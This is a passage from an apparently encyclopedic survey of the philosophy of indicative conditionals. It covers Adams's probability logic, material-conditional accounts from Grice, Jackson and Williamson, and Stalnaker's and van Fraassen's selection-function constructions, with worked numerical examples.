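Weirich (2020), in *Defending Truth Values for Indicative Conditionals*, replies that the example is special because there is a known connection between John's whereabouts and Mary's. Other conditionals with two false parts seem plainly false, such as "if she ran in the election, she won", said of a very unpopular public figure who did neither. But Edgington can agree that we should reject that sentence, since she says the same about the poll respondent. And the informant's hearer is entitled to be certain without knowing of any connection between A and C. Weirich's examples are evidence against the material conditional, but they don't supply a proposition that fits both cases.

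Weirich also disputes the row where both parts are true. She finds "if circles are round, then no unicorns exist" unacceptable, although its conditional probability is high. Edgington thinks that a person who is sure of both parts may have no use for the conditional but can hardly deny it. Their intuitions differ here, but the argument from the two questions doesn't depend on this row.

### Adams's logic of uncertainty

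An inference is usually called valid if it can't have true premises and a false conclusion. If conditionals are neither true nor false, that test doesn't apply to them, so Adams used probabilities instead. He defined the uncertainty of an ordinary sentence as 1 minus its probability, and the uncertainty of "if A, then C" as 1 − P(C|A). An inference passes Adams' test if the conclusion's uncertainty is no greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties on every probability distribution that gives all the antecedents nonzero probability.

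Adams proved that this test and the usual one agree for inferences without conditionals. So if two premises each have a probability of 0.99, anything that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.98. With a hundred such premises, the conclusion's probability may be as low as 0, because the premises' uncertainties add up to 1.

Modus ponens, the inference from "if A, C" and A to C, passes the test. Suppose A has a probability of 0.90 and C has a probability of 0.90 given A. Then "A and C" has a probability of 0.81, and C can't be less probable than that. The conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.19, and the premises' uncertainties add up to 0.20. In general, if the premises have uncertainties a and b, then

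P(C) ≥ (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b) + ab,

so the uncertainty of C is never more than a + b.

Two other familiar patterns of inference fail. Strengthening the antecedent takes us from "if A, C" to "if A and B, C". Transitivity takes us from "if A, B" and "if B, C" to "if A, C". Adams gave a counterexample to each, both about an election between Brown and Smith. The probabilities below are invented to fit his examples.

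| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Smith lives, Brown wins and Smith retires to private life | 0.48 |
| Smith dies before the election and Brown wins | 0.02 |
| Smith lives and Brown loses | 0.50 |

"If Brown wins, Smith will retire" has a probability of 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, so its uncertainty is 0.04. Strengthening the antecedent would give "if Smith dies before the election and Brown wins, Smith will retire", which has a probability of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. Transitivity needs a second premise, "if Smith dies before the election, Brown will win", which is certain here. The premises' uncertainties add up to only 0.04, but the conclusion, "if Smith dies before the election, he will retire", has an uncertainty of 1.

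Both failures come from the difference between "all" and "almost all". Smith retires in almost all the cases where Brown wins, and the exceptions are the cases where Smith is dead. Similarly, Edgington notes, all kiwis are birds and almost all birds fly, but no kiwi flies. A chain of conditionals is safe if each premise keeps the earlier suppositions in its antecedent. We can infer "if A, C" from "if A, B" and "if A and B, C", because P(C|A) is at least P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). In the election example, the second premise would have to be "if Smith dies before the election and Brown wins, Smith will retire", which nobody would accept.

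The step from "A or C" to "if not A, C" also fails, even though it looks like the reasoning of the informant's hearer. In Edgington's example, someone sees a fairly reliable clock that reads eight and is 90 percent sure that it is eight o'clock. She must then be at least 90 percent sure that it is either eight or eleven, but this gives her no reason to think that if it isn't eight, it is eleven.

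The hearer's reasoning works because she is certain that "A and not C" is false. With anything less than certainty, we have to divide:

uncertainty of "if A, C" = P(A and not C) / P(A).

The numerator is the uncertainty of A⊃C. When A is improbable, dividing by its probability can turn a small uncertainty about A⊃C into a large one about the conditional. If the woman with the clock gives eleven o'clock a probability of 0.005, her uncertainty about "eight or eleven" is 0.095, but her uncertainty about "if it isn't eight, it is eleven" is 0.095/0.10, or 0.95.

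If the premises are certain, all three failed inferences are safe, as long as the conclusion's antecedent is possible. This explains why the material conditional works well enough in mathematics. One could therefore call an inference valid whenever it preserves certainty. Edgington replies that people are rarely certain of conditionals about the world, and that certainty is hard to tell from near-certainty. If the premises are even slightly less than certain, the conclusion may have a probability of zero.

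### Truth and entailment

People call conditionals true and false, and they assert, deny and argue about them. Weirich thinks this creates a strong presumption that conditionals have truth values. Adams says that "true" has no clear ordinary sense when applied to conditionals. That is fair for "if Brown had the telegram, he took the early train" when it turns out that Brown never had it, but less convincing for "if I let go of this helium balloon, it will rise". As Weirich says, facts about helium make the balloon sentence acceptable, whatever anyone believes, and it stays acceptable if nobody lets go.

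Weirich doesn't rest her case on how people talk. She offers what she calls the Entailment Argument.

1. By definition, any sentence that a true sentence entails is true.
2. Some true sentences entail indicative conditionals.
3. So some indicative conditionals are true.

She supports the second premise with the example "all the nuts in the jar are almonds", which seems to entail "if I select a nut from the jar, I will select an almond". She mentions that Adams's followers might revise the notion of entailment, but thinks they would need a good reason to.

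An argument from probabilities suggests that "all the nuts are almonds" does not entail "if I take a nut, it will be an almond". In one example, a man hates almonds and means to take a nut from a jar only if he sees some other kind. He is 95 percent sure that the nuts are all almonds. He gives a probability of 0.04 to finding a cashew and taking it, and 0.01 to taking an almond by mistake from a jar of almonds. Otherwise he expects to take nothing. His probability of taking an almond, given that he takes a nut, is therefore 0.01/0.05, or 0.20. He seems right to doubt the conditional, since he would hardly take a nut from a jar of almonds. As Edgington stressed in 1986, a sentence can't be more probable than something it entails. If the man is right to be 95 percent sure of the generalisation and only 20 percent sure of the conditional, the first does not entail the second.

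Someone who is *certain* that the nuts are all almonds should be certain of the conditional too, provided she thinks she might take one. That would explain why the step looks like an entailment. This reply doesn't handle some of Weirich's other examples as easily, such as the step from "A entails B" to "if A, B". Edgington would say that "if he's a bachelor, he's unmarried" is certain because its consequent is certain when we suppose its antecedent. She can explain why everyone accepts the sentence, but in 1986 she couldn't call it true.

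### "Not", "and" and "or"

The objection that has most troubled defenders of the view is about compound sentences. We normally explain "not", "and" and "or" by how the truth of the whole sentence depends on the truth of its parts. On this view, "if A, C" states nothing true or false, so that explanation doesn't cover longer sentences that contain it. Probability theory doesn't help, because it has no formula for the probability of "C given A, and D given B". In 1976, Lewis gave this objection as his reason for rejecting the view.

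Some followers of Adams answer by paraphrasing "it's not the case that if A, C" as "if A, not C". The probabilities fit, since P(not C|A) is 1 − P(C|A). The forecaster who gives 0.10 to "if there is a pause, there will be doom" gives 0.90 to its denial. They also paraphrase conditionals that occur inside other conditionals. And they point out that many compounds of conditionals are rare and hard to understand, which would be surprising if conditionals were ordinary propositions.

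Edgington adds that compounds of conditionals are also hard to explain if conditionals do state propositions. If "if" is the material conditional, then "if A, C, or if not A, C" is a logical truth. Someone who rejects "if the Conservatives lose, Thatcher will resign" must then accept "if the Conservatives win, Thatcher will resign". Lewis's theory treats "if" as the material conditional, so it has trouble with the kind of sentence he used against Adams. This weakens his reason for preferring his theory to Adams', but it doesn't explain how people understand compounds.

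People easily understand some sentences that combine conditionals. Edgington's example is a mother who promises her children the beach tomorrow if it stays dry and the cinema if it's wet. The children know what to expect, and no paraphrase removes the two ifs. People can also be more or less confident of the two conditionals together, and their confidence in each doesn't determine their confidence in both. This is hard to explain if the mother is only making two conditional assertions in a row.

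Two examples in the Stanford entry show this. In Richard Bradley's, a person must pick one of two urns, only one of which contains a prize. She gives 0.50 to "If I pick the left urn, I will win" and 0.50 to "If I pick the right urn, I will win", but their conjunction should get 0. In Mark Lance's, there is a 50 percent chance that a werewolf is in the area tonight, and if it is, it will kill everyone who goes outside. "If John left by the back door, he is dead" and "If John left by the front door, he is dead" each get 0.50, and their conjunction should also get 0.50. The two conditional probabilities are the same in both examples, so a theory that supplies only those can't explain why the conjunctions should get different probabilities.

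Edgington now accepts that a systematic theory is better than paraphrase, and praises one Bradley published in 2012. He represents a conditional by pairs of worlds, each made up of the actual world and the world that would be actual if A were true. The conditional is true at a pair if C is true at the second world. When A is true, the two worlds are the same. Two conditionals with different antecedents need triples, and "and", "or" and "not" work on sets of triples as they do on sets of worlds. In the urn example, we give no probability to triples in which both the left-hand and right-hand picks would win, so the conjunction gets 0. In the werewolf example, half the probability goes to triples in which John would die whichever door he used.

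In 1986, Edgington held that conditionals have no truth conditions. On Bradley's theory they do, and some are straightforwardly true. If the prize is in the left urn, "if I pick the left urn, I'll win" is true whichever urn the speaker picks. The balloon and bachelor examples no longer pose a problem. The original view survives only in the claim that a conditional isn't an ordinary proposition, since no set of single worlds can represent it.

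The theory avoids triviality by giving up conditionalisation for conditionals. Bradley requires "if A, C" to be as probable given A as given not A, whatever a person learns. Suppose the forecaster splits each pause cell of her table evenly between pairs in which there would have been doom without a pause and pairs in which there wouldn't. Her conditional then gets 0.40 from the no-pause worlds and 0.10 from the pause worlds, for a total of 0.50. If she learns that there will be doom and conditionalises, it gets 0.41/0.42, or about 0.98. But the conditional is now certain given no pause, so Bradley's rule requires it to be certain given a pause too. To follow the rule, she has to discard pairs that her evidence didn't rule out.

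## The view that "if" is the material conditional

Bradley's triples satisfy Adams' thesis only because he gives up ordinary conditionalisation. Someone who wants to keep the usual laws of probability and have each conditional express the same proposition for everyone can instead give up the thesis and identify "if A, C" with A⊃C. Lewis did this after his proof, and Frank Jackson and Timothy Williamson have also defended these truth conditions.

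No triviality proof is a problem for the material conditional. The forecaster gives "no pause ⊃ doom" a probability of 0.60. If she learns that there will be doom, its probability rises to 1. If she learns that there will be no doom, the conditional is true only if there is a pause, so its probability falls to 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31. Weighting these results by the probabilities of doom and no doom gives 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.31, which is her original 0.60. The truth tables also give definite probabilities to negated, conjoined and nested conditionals.

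### From "or" to "if"

The main argument for the view starts from an inference that seems obvious. A bag holds two balls, x and y, and all you know about their colour is that at least one is red. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, you therefore know that if x isn't red, y is.

If "A or C" always entails "if not A, C", then "if" is the material conditional. Everyone agrees that "if not A, C" is false when A and C are both false, so it entails "A or C". The two sentences therefore entail each other and are true at the same worlds, which are exactly the worlds where "not A ⊃ C" is true.

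A rule called conditional proof gives the same result. If C follows from some premise together with A, the rule lets us infer "if A, C" from the premise alone. Take the premise that A and not-C aren't both true. Together with A, it gives C. So by itself it gives "if A, C", and it is just another way of writing A⊃C. (Gibbard reached the same conclusion from import-export.)

But followers of Adams can accept the inference about the bag, because its premise is certain. They reject the same kind of inference when the premise is only probable, as with the woman and her clock. On the material conditional view, she should be at least 90 percent sure that if it isn't eight, it is eleven. Defenders of that view have to accept this and explain why it seems wrong.

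### Sue's job offer

Edgington's example of Sue and the job raises the same problem with exact numbers.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sue gets no offer | 0.90 |
| Sue gets an offer and accepts | 0.09 |
| Sue gets an offer and declines | 0.01 |

Given an offer, Sue is only 10 percent likely to decline, but "offer ⊃ decline" is true in the first and third rows, which gives it 91 percent. "Offer ⊃ accept" is 99 percent probable. The two add up to 1.90 because the worlds without an offer count in favour of both. In general,

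P(A⊃C) + P(A⊃not C) = 1 + P(not A).

Edgington thinks we would be worse off if we used "if" as the material conditional. A man whose partner is going away may say that he probably won't need to get in touch, but that if he has to, he will need a phone number. He wouldn't say that if he has to, he will manage by telepathy. Both material conditionals are probable because he probably won't need to get in touch. If his confidence in conditionals matched those probabilities, he would be confident of the one about telepathy too.

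### Saying less than one knows

The philosopher H. P. Grice defended the view that "if" is the material conditional in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Suppose someone asks a speaker where John is. The speaker is sure that John is in the pub, and knows that John never goes near libraries, but answers "He is either in the pub or in the library". The answer is true but misleading, because a hearer will assume that the speaker can't be more precise. Grice thought that "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library" would be true and misleading in the same way.

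Lewis turned this into an account of assertability in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*. A truthful speaker asserts only what she thinks very probably true, so assertability normally matches probability. But if A⊃C is probable mostly because A is improbable, she could say "not A", which is stronger and nearly as probable. The conditional is then needlessly uninformative, and its assertability drops below its probability. In Sue's case, "she won't get an offer" has a probability of 0.90, and the conditional is only 0.01 more probable. For the conditional's assertability to match P(C|A), it has to drop by 0.81, from 0.91 to 0.10.

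In *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals* (1979), Jackson accepted Lewis's truth conditions but rejected this explanation. It implies that we should assert a stronger claim instead of a conditional when the two are about equally probable. But it is fine to say that if the sun goes out of existence in ten minutes, the earth will be dark in about eighteen, even though the stronger claim that the sun won't go out of existence is practically as probable. The explanation also applies equally to "or" and "if", so it doesn't explain why people readily accept the truth table for "or" and resist the one for "if".

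Jackson also compared two ways of continuing the remark "The sun will come up tomorrow". One speaker adds that if it doesn't, it won't matter, and another adds that if it doesn't, the world will have ended. If "if" is the material conditional, both of the longer remarks are equivalent to the original one, so neither is stronger than the other, but only the one about the end of the world is a sensible thing to say.

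### Jackson's robustness

Jackson pointed out that people often have a good reason to make the weaker of two claims. Suppose a man reads a smudged racing result and can make out only that the winner's name begins with H. The only horses that fit are Hyperion and Hydrogen, and Hydrogen had very little chance of winning. "Hyperion or Hydrogen won" is barely more probable than "Hyperion won", but it is worth saying because a hearer who learns that Hyperion lost can still rely on it. If the man had read Hyperion's name clearly, he would have to withdraw the disjunction on learning that Hyperion lost.

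Jackson calls a statement robust with respect to some information if it is highly probable and stays highly probable given that information. On his account, speakers use "if" to signal that A⊃C is robust with respect to A. He compares this with using "but" to signal a contrast, which doesn't change the fact that "A but C" is true whenever A and C are. Proper assertion of "if A, C" therefore requires that A⊃C be highly probable and stay highly probable given A.

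1. P(A⊃C) is high.
2. P(A⊃C|A) is high.

Given A, the material conditional A ⊃ C is true exactly when C is, so its probability given A equals P(C|A). Its unconditional probability is never lower than that. Both requirements are therefore met to the extent that P(C|A) is high, which is Adams' thesis understood as a claim about assertability. Learning of an offer would cut the probability of "offer ⊃ decline" from 0.91 to 0.10, so nobody should assert the conditional.

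Jackson objected to merely stipulating that "if" has the truth conditions of the material conditional and that its assertability is measured by P(C|A), because "conjoining is not explaining". He explained the connection by saying that people want to use conditionals in modus ponens. Someone who accepts A⊃C and then learns A can infer C only if learning A doesn't destroy her reason for accepting A⊃C.

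He did not make robustness a condition of truth. We allow that one sentence of the form "If I write down the number n, I will write down the number of molecules in this room" is true, although no sentence of that form is robust.

Lewis adopted Jackson's account in his 1986 postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*. One example that helped persuade him was "Fred will not study, and if he does he still won't pass". On Lewis's old account, asserting the first half should make the second half pointless, whereas on Jackson's the speaker adds the second half for hearers who doubt the first.

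Lewis also noticed that a consequent can be highly probable given the antecedent even though the speaker would drop the conditional on learning the antecedent. He could properly say "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it", since a KGB able to install a president could presumably control the news. But if he *learned* that Reagan worked for the KGB, he would believe it, and would drop the conditional instead of concluding that he would never believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the example ends "I'll never find out".

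Jackson at first explained robustness in terms of what a speaker would still believe on learning the antecedent. He later defined it as a high P(A⊃C|A), which fits the KGB case. The change slightly weakens his explanation, because hearers need a statement that would survive their learning the antecedent. Lewis replied that conditional probability is easier to judge and usually a good guide to what would survive, so it isn't surprising that "if" came to signal high conditional probability.

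### Beliefs that nobody asserts

Grice, Lewis and Jackson were explaining when a conditional is fit to assert. Edgington objects that the problem already arises for belief. Someone who is sure that John is in the pub can't consistently disbelieve "he's in the pub or the library", but can apparently disbelieve "if he's not in the pub, he's in the library". She suggests asking a cooperative person who understands that we want her opinion of the statements, not of whether they would be good remarks. That person would presumably reject "if Sue gets an offer, she'll decline". Yet the material conditional is false only if Sue gets an offer and accepts, which has a probability of just 0.09.

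Jackson tried to explain why people reject conditionals that, on his view, they should think probably true. People don't normally reject "he is poor but happy" just because they see no contrast between the two. But he thought a signal does affect whether people agree with a statement when the signal's being correct would guarantee that the statement is probable. Suppose someone says that the next club president will be Tom, Dick or Harry. A listener who thinks Tom is the favourite, and George his nearest rival, will disagree, despite thinking that one of the three will probably win. Conditionals fit this pattern because a high P(C|A) guarantees a high P(A⊃C). This explains disagreement in conversation well, but Edgington's objection also covers private opinions, where nobody is signalling anything.

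On her reading, Jackson came to hold that people mistakenly use conditionals as if there were a proposition with probability P(C|A). She doubts they would gain anything by correcting the mistake.

Sentences that contain conditionals raise a further problem. We can safely say of an unseen figure, "It's not the case that if it's a pentagon, it has six sides". But if "if" is the material conditional, this means that the figure is a pentagon without six sides, which is false if it is a square. Grice and Jackson explain why people won't assert something probable, but not why they would confidently assert something that, on this view, may well be improbable.

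### Williamson's rule of thumb

Williamson's *Suppose and Tell* (2020) concedes much more to Adams. He agrees that people judge conditionals by supposing the antecedent, even in private thought, and that their credence in "if A, C" is then P(C|A). But he regards this procedure as a heuristic that usually works and sometimes misleads. He argues that applying it without exception leads to contradictions, using reasoning similar to that of the triviality theorems. Some of our judgements about conditionals must then be wrong whatever "if" means, so a conflict with those judgements doesn't refute the material conditional view.

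Malte Willer, in his review of *Suppose and Tell*, reports one of Williamson's main reasons for thinking that "if" means the material conditional. Among all propositions whose probability is guaranteed to be at least P(C|A), A⊃C is the strongest. Let X be any proposition with that guarantee, and take a person who is certain of A⊃C but gives some credence to A. Her P(C|A) is 1, so she must be certain of X. Since she could give some credence to any world where A⊃C is true, X must be true at all of them. So X can't be stronger than A⊃C. On this view of "if", the rule of thumb can make people underconfident in a conditional, but never overconfident.

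Williamson's other reason concerns testimony. We accept conditionals from people we trust, as we accept their other statements. Suppose an expert psychiatrist reports that a certain area of the brain is enlarged in congenital liars. Her audience can infer that if *she* is a congenital liar, that area of her brain is enlarged. But if they suppose that she is a congenital liar, they have little reason to believe her report, so by the rule of thumb they should not accept the conditional. Williamson thinks the material conditional best explains both habits, because its content is the same for speaker and hearer.

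In another of his examples, two engineers at a nuclear plant see different warning lights. One reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating, and the other reports that if it is working, the core is not overheating. A controller who trusts both can't give both consequents a high probability given that the detector is working. Edgington replies that people who assert conditionals are nearly always ignorant of something relevant, so we should expect such clashes. Each engineer is committed to the corresponding material conditional, and the controller can infer from the two that the detector isn't working, whether or not "if" means ⊃. *Williamson on conditionals and testimony* (2023) also argues that conflicting testimony supports neither the material conditional nor the claim that the supposing procedure is fallible.

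Others dispute the inconsistency. Salerno, in *Suppositional Attitudes and the Reliability of Heuristics for Assessing Conditionals*, traces it to Williamson's stipulations about what rejecting something under a supposition involves, and thinks that another natural reading avoids it. *Non-propositionalism and the Suppositional Rule* offers a way to avoid it that followers of Adams and other theorists can use. Willer notes Williamson's assumption that we can always chain inferences. On some theories, we can infer "A or C" from A, and "if not A, C" from "A or C", but not "if not A, C" from A. If any of these replies works, we have less reason to expect that our ordinary judgements must be mistaken.

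Williamson compares the procedure to the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes them, which fails for "this sentence is false" and is otherwise dependable. But even if the procedure is inconsistent, the errors he attributes to it are very common, because P(C|A) and P(A⊃C) differ whenever a person is certain neither of A nor of C given A. Willer objects that a theory of meaning should help explain how people use and understand sentences, and this one reliably conflicts with what they do. Williamson replies that developed sciences typically have a large gap between theory and observation.

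### Warnings and reassurances

The gap matters most for unlikely dangers. Edgington imagines planning a trip when the chance of snow is 0.5 and the chance that the road will be impassable if it snows is 0.2. "Snow ⊃ impassable road" is true if it doesn't snow (0.50) or if it snows and the road is impassable (0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10), so its probability is 0.60. If the forecast improves and the chance of snow falls to 0.25, that probability rises to 0.80, although the chance that the road will be impassable if it snows is still 0.2.

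The same thing happens to the forecaster's conditionals about a pause if her probability of doom given a pause stays at 0.10 while a pause becomes less likely.

| Probability of a pause | "Pause ⊃ doom" | "Pause ⊃ no doom" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.820 | 0.980 |
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The warning and the reassurance both approach certainty, and neither change reflects any news about what a pause would lead to.

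Jackson would reply that nobody should issue or heed a warning on this basis. He discusses Lewis's example of a man gathering mushrooms who wants a delicious one for himself and tells his companion, "You won't eat that one and live". The man expects his companion to leave it alone, so he expects to have told the truth. The companion infers that if he eats it, he will die. That inference needs a premise that would still be probable if he ate the mushroom, and the speaker knows that this one would not be. A warning about a pause misleads in the same way if it is probable only because a pause is improbable. This is a good reason to plan with the 0.10 and ignore the 0.82. But the probability that the conditional is *true* then has no role in planning, and Edgington thinks that judgements of P(A⊃C) are of little use.

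Williamson says that the rule of thumb errs "on the side of caution". In the snow example, the supposed error grows from 0.40 to 0.60 as snow becomes less likely, and Edgington can't see why people would become more cautious as the danger decreases. Putting too little confidence in a conditional is cautious only when the conditional is a reassurance, and is reckless when it is a warning.

The material conditional view also has trouble with improbable conditionals. When a medical expert says you are unlikely to become seriously ill if you catch a virus, you don't conclude that you will probably catch it. But A⊃C can be improbable only if A is probable, so if her "if" were the material conditional, that conclusion would follow, and she would contradict herself by adding that you probably won't catch it.

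## The view that what a conditional says depends on the evidence

On Stalnaker's theory, the virus expert is consistent, because a conditional can be false when its antecedent is false. If you never catch the virus, we consider a world where you catch it and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. "If you catch it, you will become seriously ill" is true if you become seriously ill in that world, and false if you don't. The expert can therefore think both that you probably won't catch the virus and that the conditional is probably false.

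Stalnaker still held that conditionals express propositions, but he did not treat them as material conditionals. The drawback is that "if A, C" can express different propositions for people with different evidence.

### Selecting a world

Stalnaker took the Ramsey test as an account of how people decide whether to believe a conditional, and he wanted truth conditions to match. In 1968 he called a possible world "the ontological analogue of a stock of hypothetical beliefs", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His truth conditions replace the beliefs a person has when supposing A with a single possible world in which A is true and as little else as possible has changed.

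A selection function picks that world. For an antecedent A and a world w, it gives a world f(A, w), and "if A, C" is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w). The version of the theory in *Sequence and Consequence* places four conditions on the function.

- A is true at the selected world.
- If A is already true at w, the function selects w itself.
- The function never selects more than one world.
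- If B is true at the world selected for A, and A is true at the world selected for B, they are the same world.

When A is true at w, the function selects w itself, so the conditional is true at w exactly when its consequent is. The choice of function therefore matters only where A is false. The last condition supports an inference called Reciprocity. For example, from "Bob will come if Ann does" and "Ann will come if Bob does", it follows that whatever will happen if Ann comes will also happen if Bob comes.

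For indicative conditionals, Stalnaker added a rule about evidence. In a conversation, the live worlds are those compatible with what the speakers take for granted. For one person thinking alone, they are the worlds she hasn't ruled out. If A is true at some live world, then at every live world the selection function must pick a live world where A is true. Live worlds therefore count as closer than worlds that have been ruled out, however similar those are to the actual world.

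This is how Stalnaker answers Edgington's argument about the informant. Once the forecaster has learned that there won't be a pause without doom, every live pause world is a doom world. The function must select a doom world, so "if there is a pause, there will be doom" now expresses a proposition she is certain of. Edgington's argument rules out a single proposition that fits the forecaster's credences both before and after the news, but Stalnaker allows the conditional to express a different proposition each time.

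### The short straws

The rule about live possibilities narrows the choice of world but usually leaves many candidates. In Stalnaker's original theory, similarity determines which of them is selected. Edgington tests this with a kind of example she learned from James Studd. You are about to pick one of 100 straws that look the same from where you stand. Ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that if the straw you pick is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm?

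Ten straws are over 10 cm and only one of them is under 15 cm, so the conditional's probability seems to be 10 percent. But if you pick a 10 cm straw, the most similar world where your straw is over 10 cm is presumably one where it is 11 cm, so the conditional is true. It is also true if you pick the 11 cm straw. On the similarity account, its probability is therefore 91 percent.

The calculation behind the 91 percent is an example of what Lewis called imaging. To image on A, we move all the weight of each world where A is false to the world that the selection function picks for it, and leave the A-worlds' own weight where it is. C's probability is then the probability that Stalnaker's "if A, C" is true, since weight ends up on a C-world exactly when it started at a world where the conditional was true. Conditionalising instead divides the weight of the worlds where A is false among all the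 A-worlds, in proportion to the weight they already had.

| Length of the straw | At first | After conditionalising on "over 10 cm" | After imaging on "over 10 cm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 cm | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 20 cm | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Stalnaker's conditionals match suppositions if supposing something is defined as imaging on it. *Tenable conditionals* grants that definitions of this kind work, but calls the approach "highly problematic". The straws example gives one reason to doubt that supposing is imaging. Someone who knows how many straws there are of each length, and supposes that the straw is over 10 cm, doesn't become 91 percent confident that it is 11 cm.

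There also isn't always a single most similar world. If you don't toss a coin, many different sequences of ten tosses seem equally close to what happened. One could then require C to be true at all the closest worlds. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (Flaminio, Godo and Rosella, 2025) extends imaging to selection functions that pick several worlds. It shows that the probability of the conditional is then generally a "belief function", a measure on which "if A, C" and "if A, not C" can add up to less than 1. But requiring C to be true at all the closest worlds gives a result that is hard to accept for the coin. It is almost certain that if you toss it ten times, you will get at least one head, yet the conditional comes out false because one of the closest worlds is presumably a run of ten tails.

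Stalnaker preferred to say that a conditional is indeterminate when different choices among the tied worlds would give it different truth values. Edgington points out that this doesn't much help someone wondering whether, if she picks a red ball, it will have a black spot. Ninety percent of the red balls have spots, and she would rather hear that the conditional is 90 percent likely than that it is indeterminate.

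### Drawing worlds at random

The straws example counts against selecting a world by similarity, but a world could be selected in another way. In 1976 van Fraassen published a construction that selects one by chance. An imaginary urn contains the worlds in proportion to their probabilities, and we draw from it endlessly, putting each world back before drawing the next. The first draw is the actual world. "If A, C" is true of the sequence if C is true at the first A-world in it.

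For the forecast, we look for the first world without a pause. There is a 0.40 chance that the first draw has no pause and doom, which makes the conditional true, and a 0.40 chance that it has no pause and no doom, which makes it false. Otherwise, with probability 0.20, the first draw has a pause and we draw again from the same urn. The conditional's probability is therefore

0.40 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + …) = 0.40/0.80 = 0.50.

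The same sum works for any A with a probability above 0:

P(A and C) × (1 + P(not A) + P(not A)² + …) = P(A and C)/P(A) = P(C|A).

With the straws, it gives 0.01/0.10, or 10 percent.

This construction solves the problem that pause worlds posed for earlier candidates. The conditional needed a probability of 0.10 from the pause worlds, which have a total probability of 0.20. It now gets that 0.10 because half of the sequences that begin with a pause, by probability, have doom in their first world without a pause. Hájek's counting argument doesn't apply because there are now infinitely many sequences to combine instead of four cells. The construction works whatever probabilities the conditional-free sentences start with.

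Two sequences of draws can begin with the same pause world and differ in what comes next, so no fact about that world decides whether there would be doom if there were no pause. This raises the question of what the later draws represent. *Sequence and Consequence* cites Justin Khoo's 2022 book for a picture of this kind, in which the way the world is settles the factual questions, and the remaining questions reflect how we think or talk. On this picture, what a conditional says is very different from an ordinary proposition such as "it will rain tomorrow". This brings the view close to that of Adams, who would agree that after a pause no further fact could make the forecaster right.

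Because the draws are independent, some conjunctions of conditionals also get the wrong probability. In Bradley's example, where only one of two urns holds a prize, the conditionals about picking left and picking right should never both be true. But the first left-hand pick and the first right-hand pick in a random sequence are separate draws, and each wins with probability 0.50, so the conjunction of the two conditionals gets 0.25. Lance's pair of conditionals about the werewolf also gets 0.25, although it should get 0.50. A selection function that held the location of the prize or the werewolf fixed would give the right answers, but it is guaranteed to match conditional probability only if the antecedent is no evidence about the fact held fixed.

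### A new urn for new evidence

Van Fraassen's propositions obey the ordinary laws of probability, so Lewis's proof applies to them if the forecaster keeps the same proposition after learning something. If she learns that there will be doom, the probability of her old proposition rises only to 0.41/0.42, or about 0.98, as it did with Bradley's pairs of worlds, but Adams' thesis requires it to be 1.

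The remedy is to change the urn when the evidence changes. If she removes the worlds without doom and draws a new sequence from the rest, every world in the sequence is a doom world, so the conditional is certain.

| What she learns | Probability of the old proposition | Probability of what the sentence now expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| There will be doom | 0.98 | 1 |
| There will be no doom | 0.16 | 0 |

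The figures for the old proposition average 0.50 when we weight them by the probabilities of doom and no doom, as the law of total probability requires. The other figures average 0.42, which doesn't violate that law because they belong to different propositions. Lewis's proof works only if both columns give figures for the same proposition.

Hájek and Hall's proof from a single update fails in the same way. When the forecaster learns that there will be no pause, the probability of the old proposition "if there is a pause or there is doom, there is a pause" falls only from 1/3 to 1/6, because some sequences begin with neither a pause nor doom and then reach a pause. The sentence gets the required probability of 0 because it now expresses a different proposition.

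Bacon (2015), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, turns this idea into a precise thesis. Someone whose total evidence is E should give "if A, C", as used in a context where E is salient, the same credence as she gives C conditional on A. Bacon proves that the thesis is consistent by constructing two models with selection functions. These functions can't be measures of similarity, and he defends a probabilistic account of selection instead.

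Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, calls a similar principle the Local Thesis:

P_c(A→_c C) = P_c(C|A), provided P_c(A) is above 0.

The subscript c stands for a context, which supplies a body of information. The thesis requires the probabilities and the proposition to depend on the same body of information. It doesn't specify what credence a person should give to the proposition that someone with different information would express.

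Schultheis illustrates what goes wrong without the subscripts. In the example, you don't know whether Milo is at a picnic or what mood he is in. If one proposition satisfied the thesis for everyone, it would have to be false wherever Milo is in a bad mood, as in the third line of Lewis's proof. So if you learned that "if Milo is at a picnic, he is in a good mood", you would have to be certain that he is in a good mood, even though he may not be at a picnic. Van Fraassen's conditional doesn't have this consequence. If the forecaster learned the proposition her sentence initially expresses, her credence in doom would rise only to 0.41/0.50, or 0.82.

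### Conditionals inside conditionals

Schultheis writes that the Local Thesis isn't subject to any triviality results. That is right for conditionals whose parts contain no conditionals. But Stalnaker's proof in his 1974 letter concerns one person in one context, so indexing everything to a context doesn't block it. The letter replied to a draft of van Fraassen's paper, which had seemed to leave open whether the thesis could hold for the whole language. Schultheis acknowledges that the thesis Bacon showed to be tenable is only very close to the Local Thesis.

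How much of Stalnaker's thesis survives depends on the logic of "if". Van Fraassen proved that his construction satisfies the thesis for two kinds of nested sentence, those with a simple conditional as the consequent ("if A, then if B, C") and those with a simple conditional as the antecedent ("if (C if B), then D"). *Sequence and Consequence* (latest version May 2026) extends this to antecedents that join any number of simple conditionals with "and", and to consequents of any complexity. It also constructs models from branching trees, in which each world has its own endless list of alternatives, each of those has its own list, and so on.

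| Construction | Antecedents for which the thesis holds | Consequents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, as extended by *Sequence and Consequence* | Conditional-free sentences, simple conditionals and conjunctions of these | Any | The thesis fails for "A, or if B, C" and "if A, then if B, C" as antecedents |
| Trees | Conditional-free sentences | Any | The thesis also fails for simple conditionals as antecedents |
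| Bacon's models | Any | Any | Reciprocity fails |

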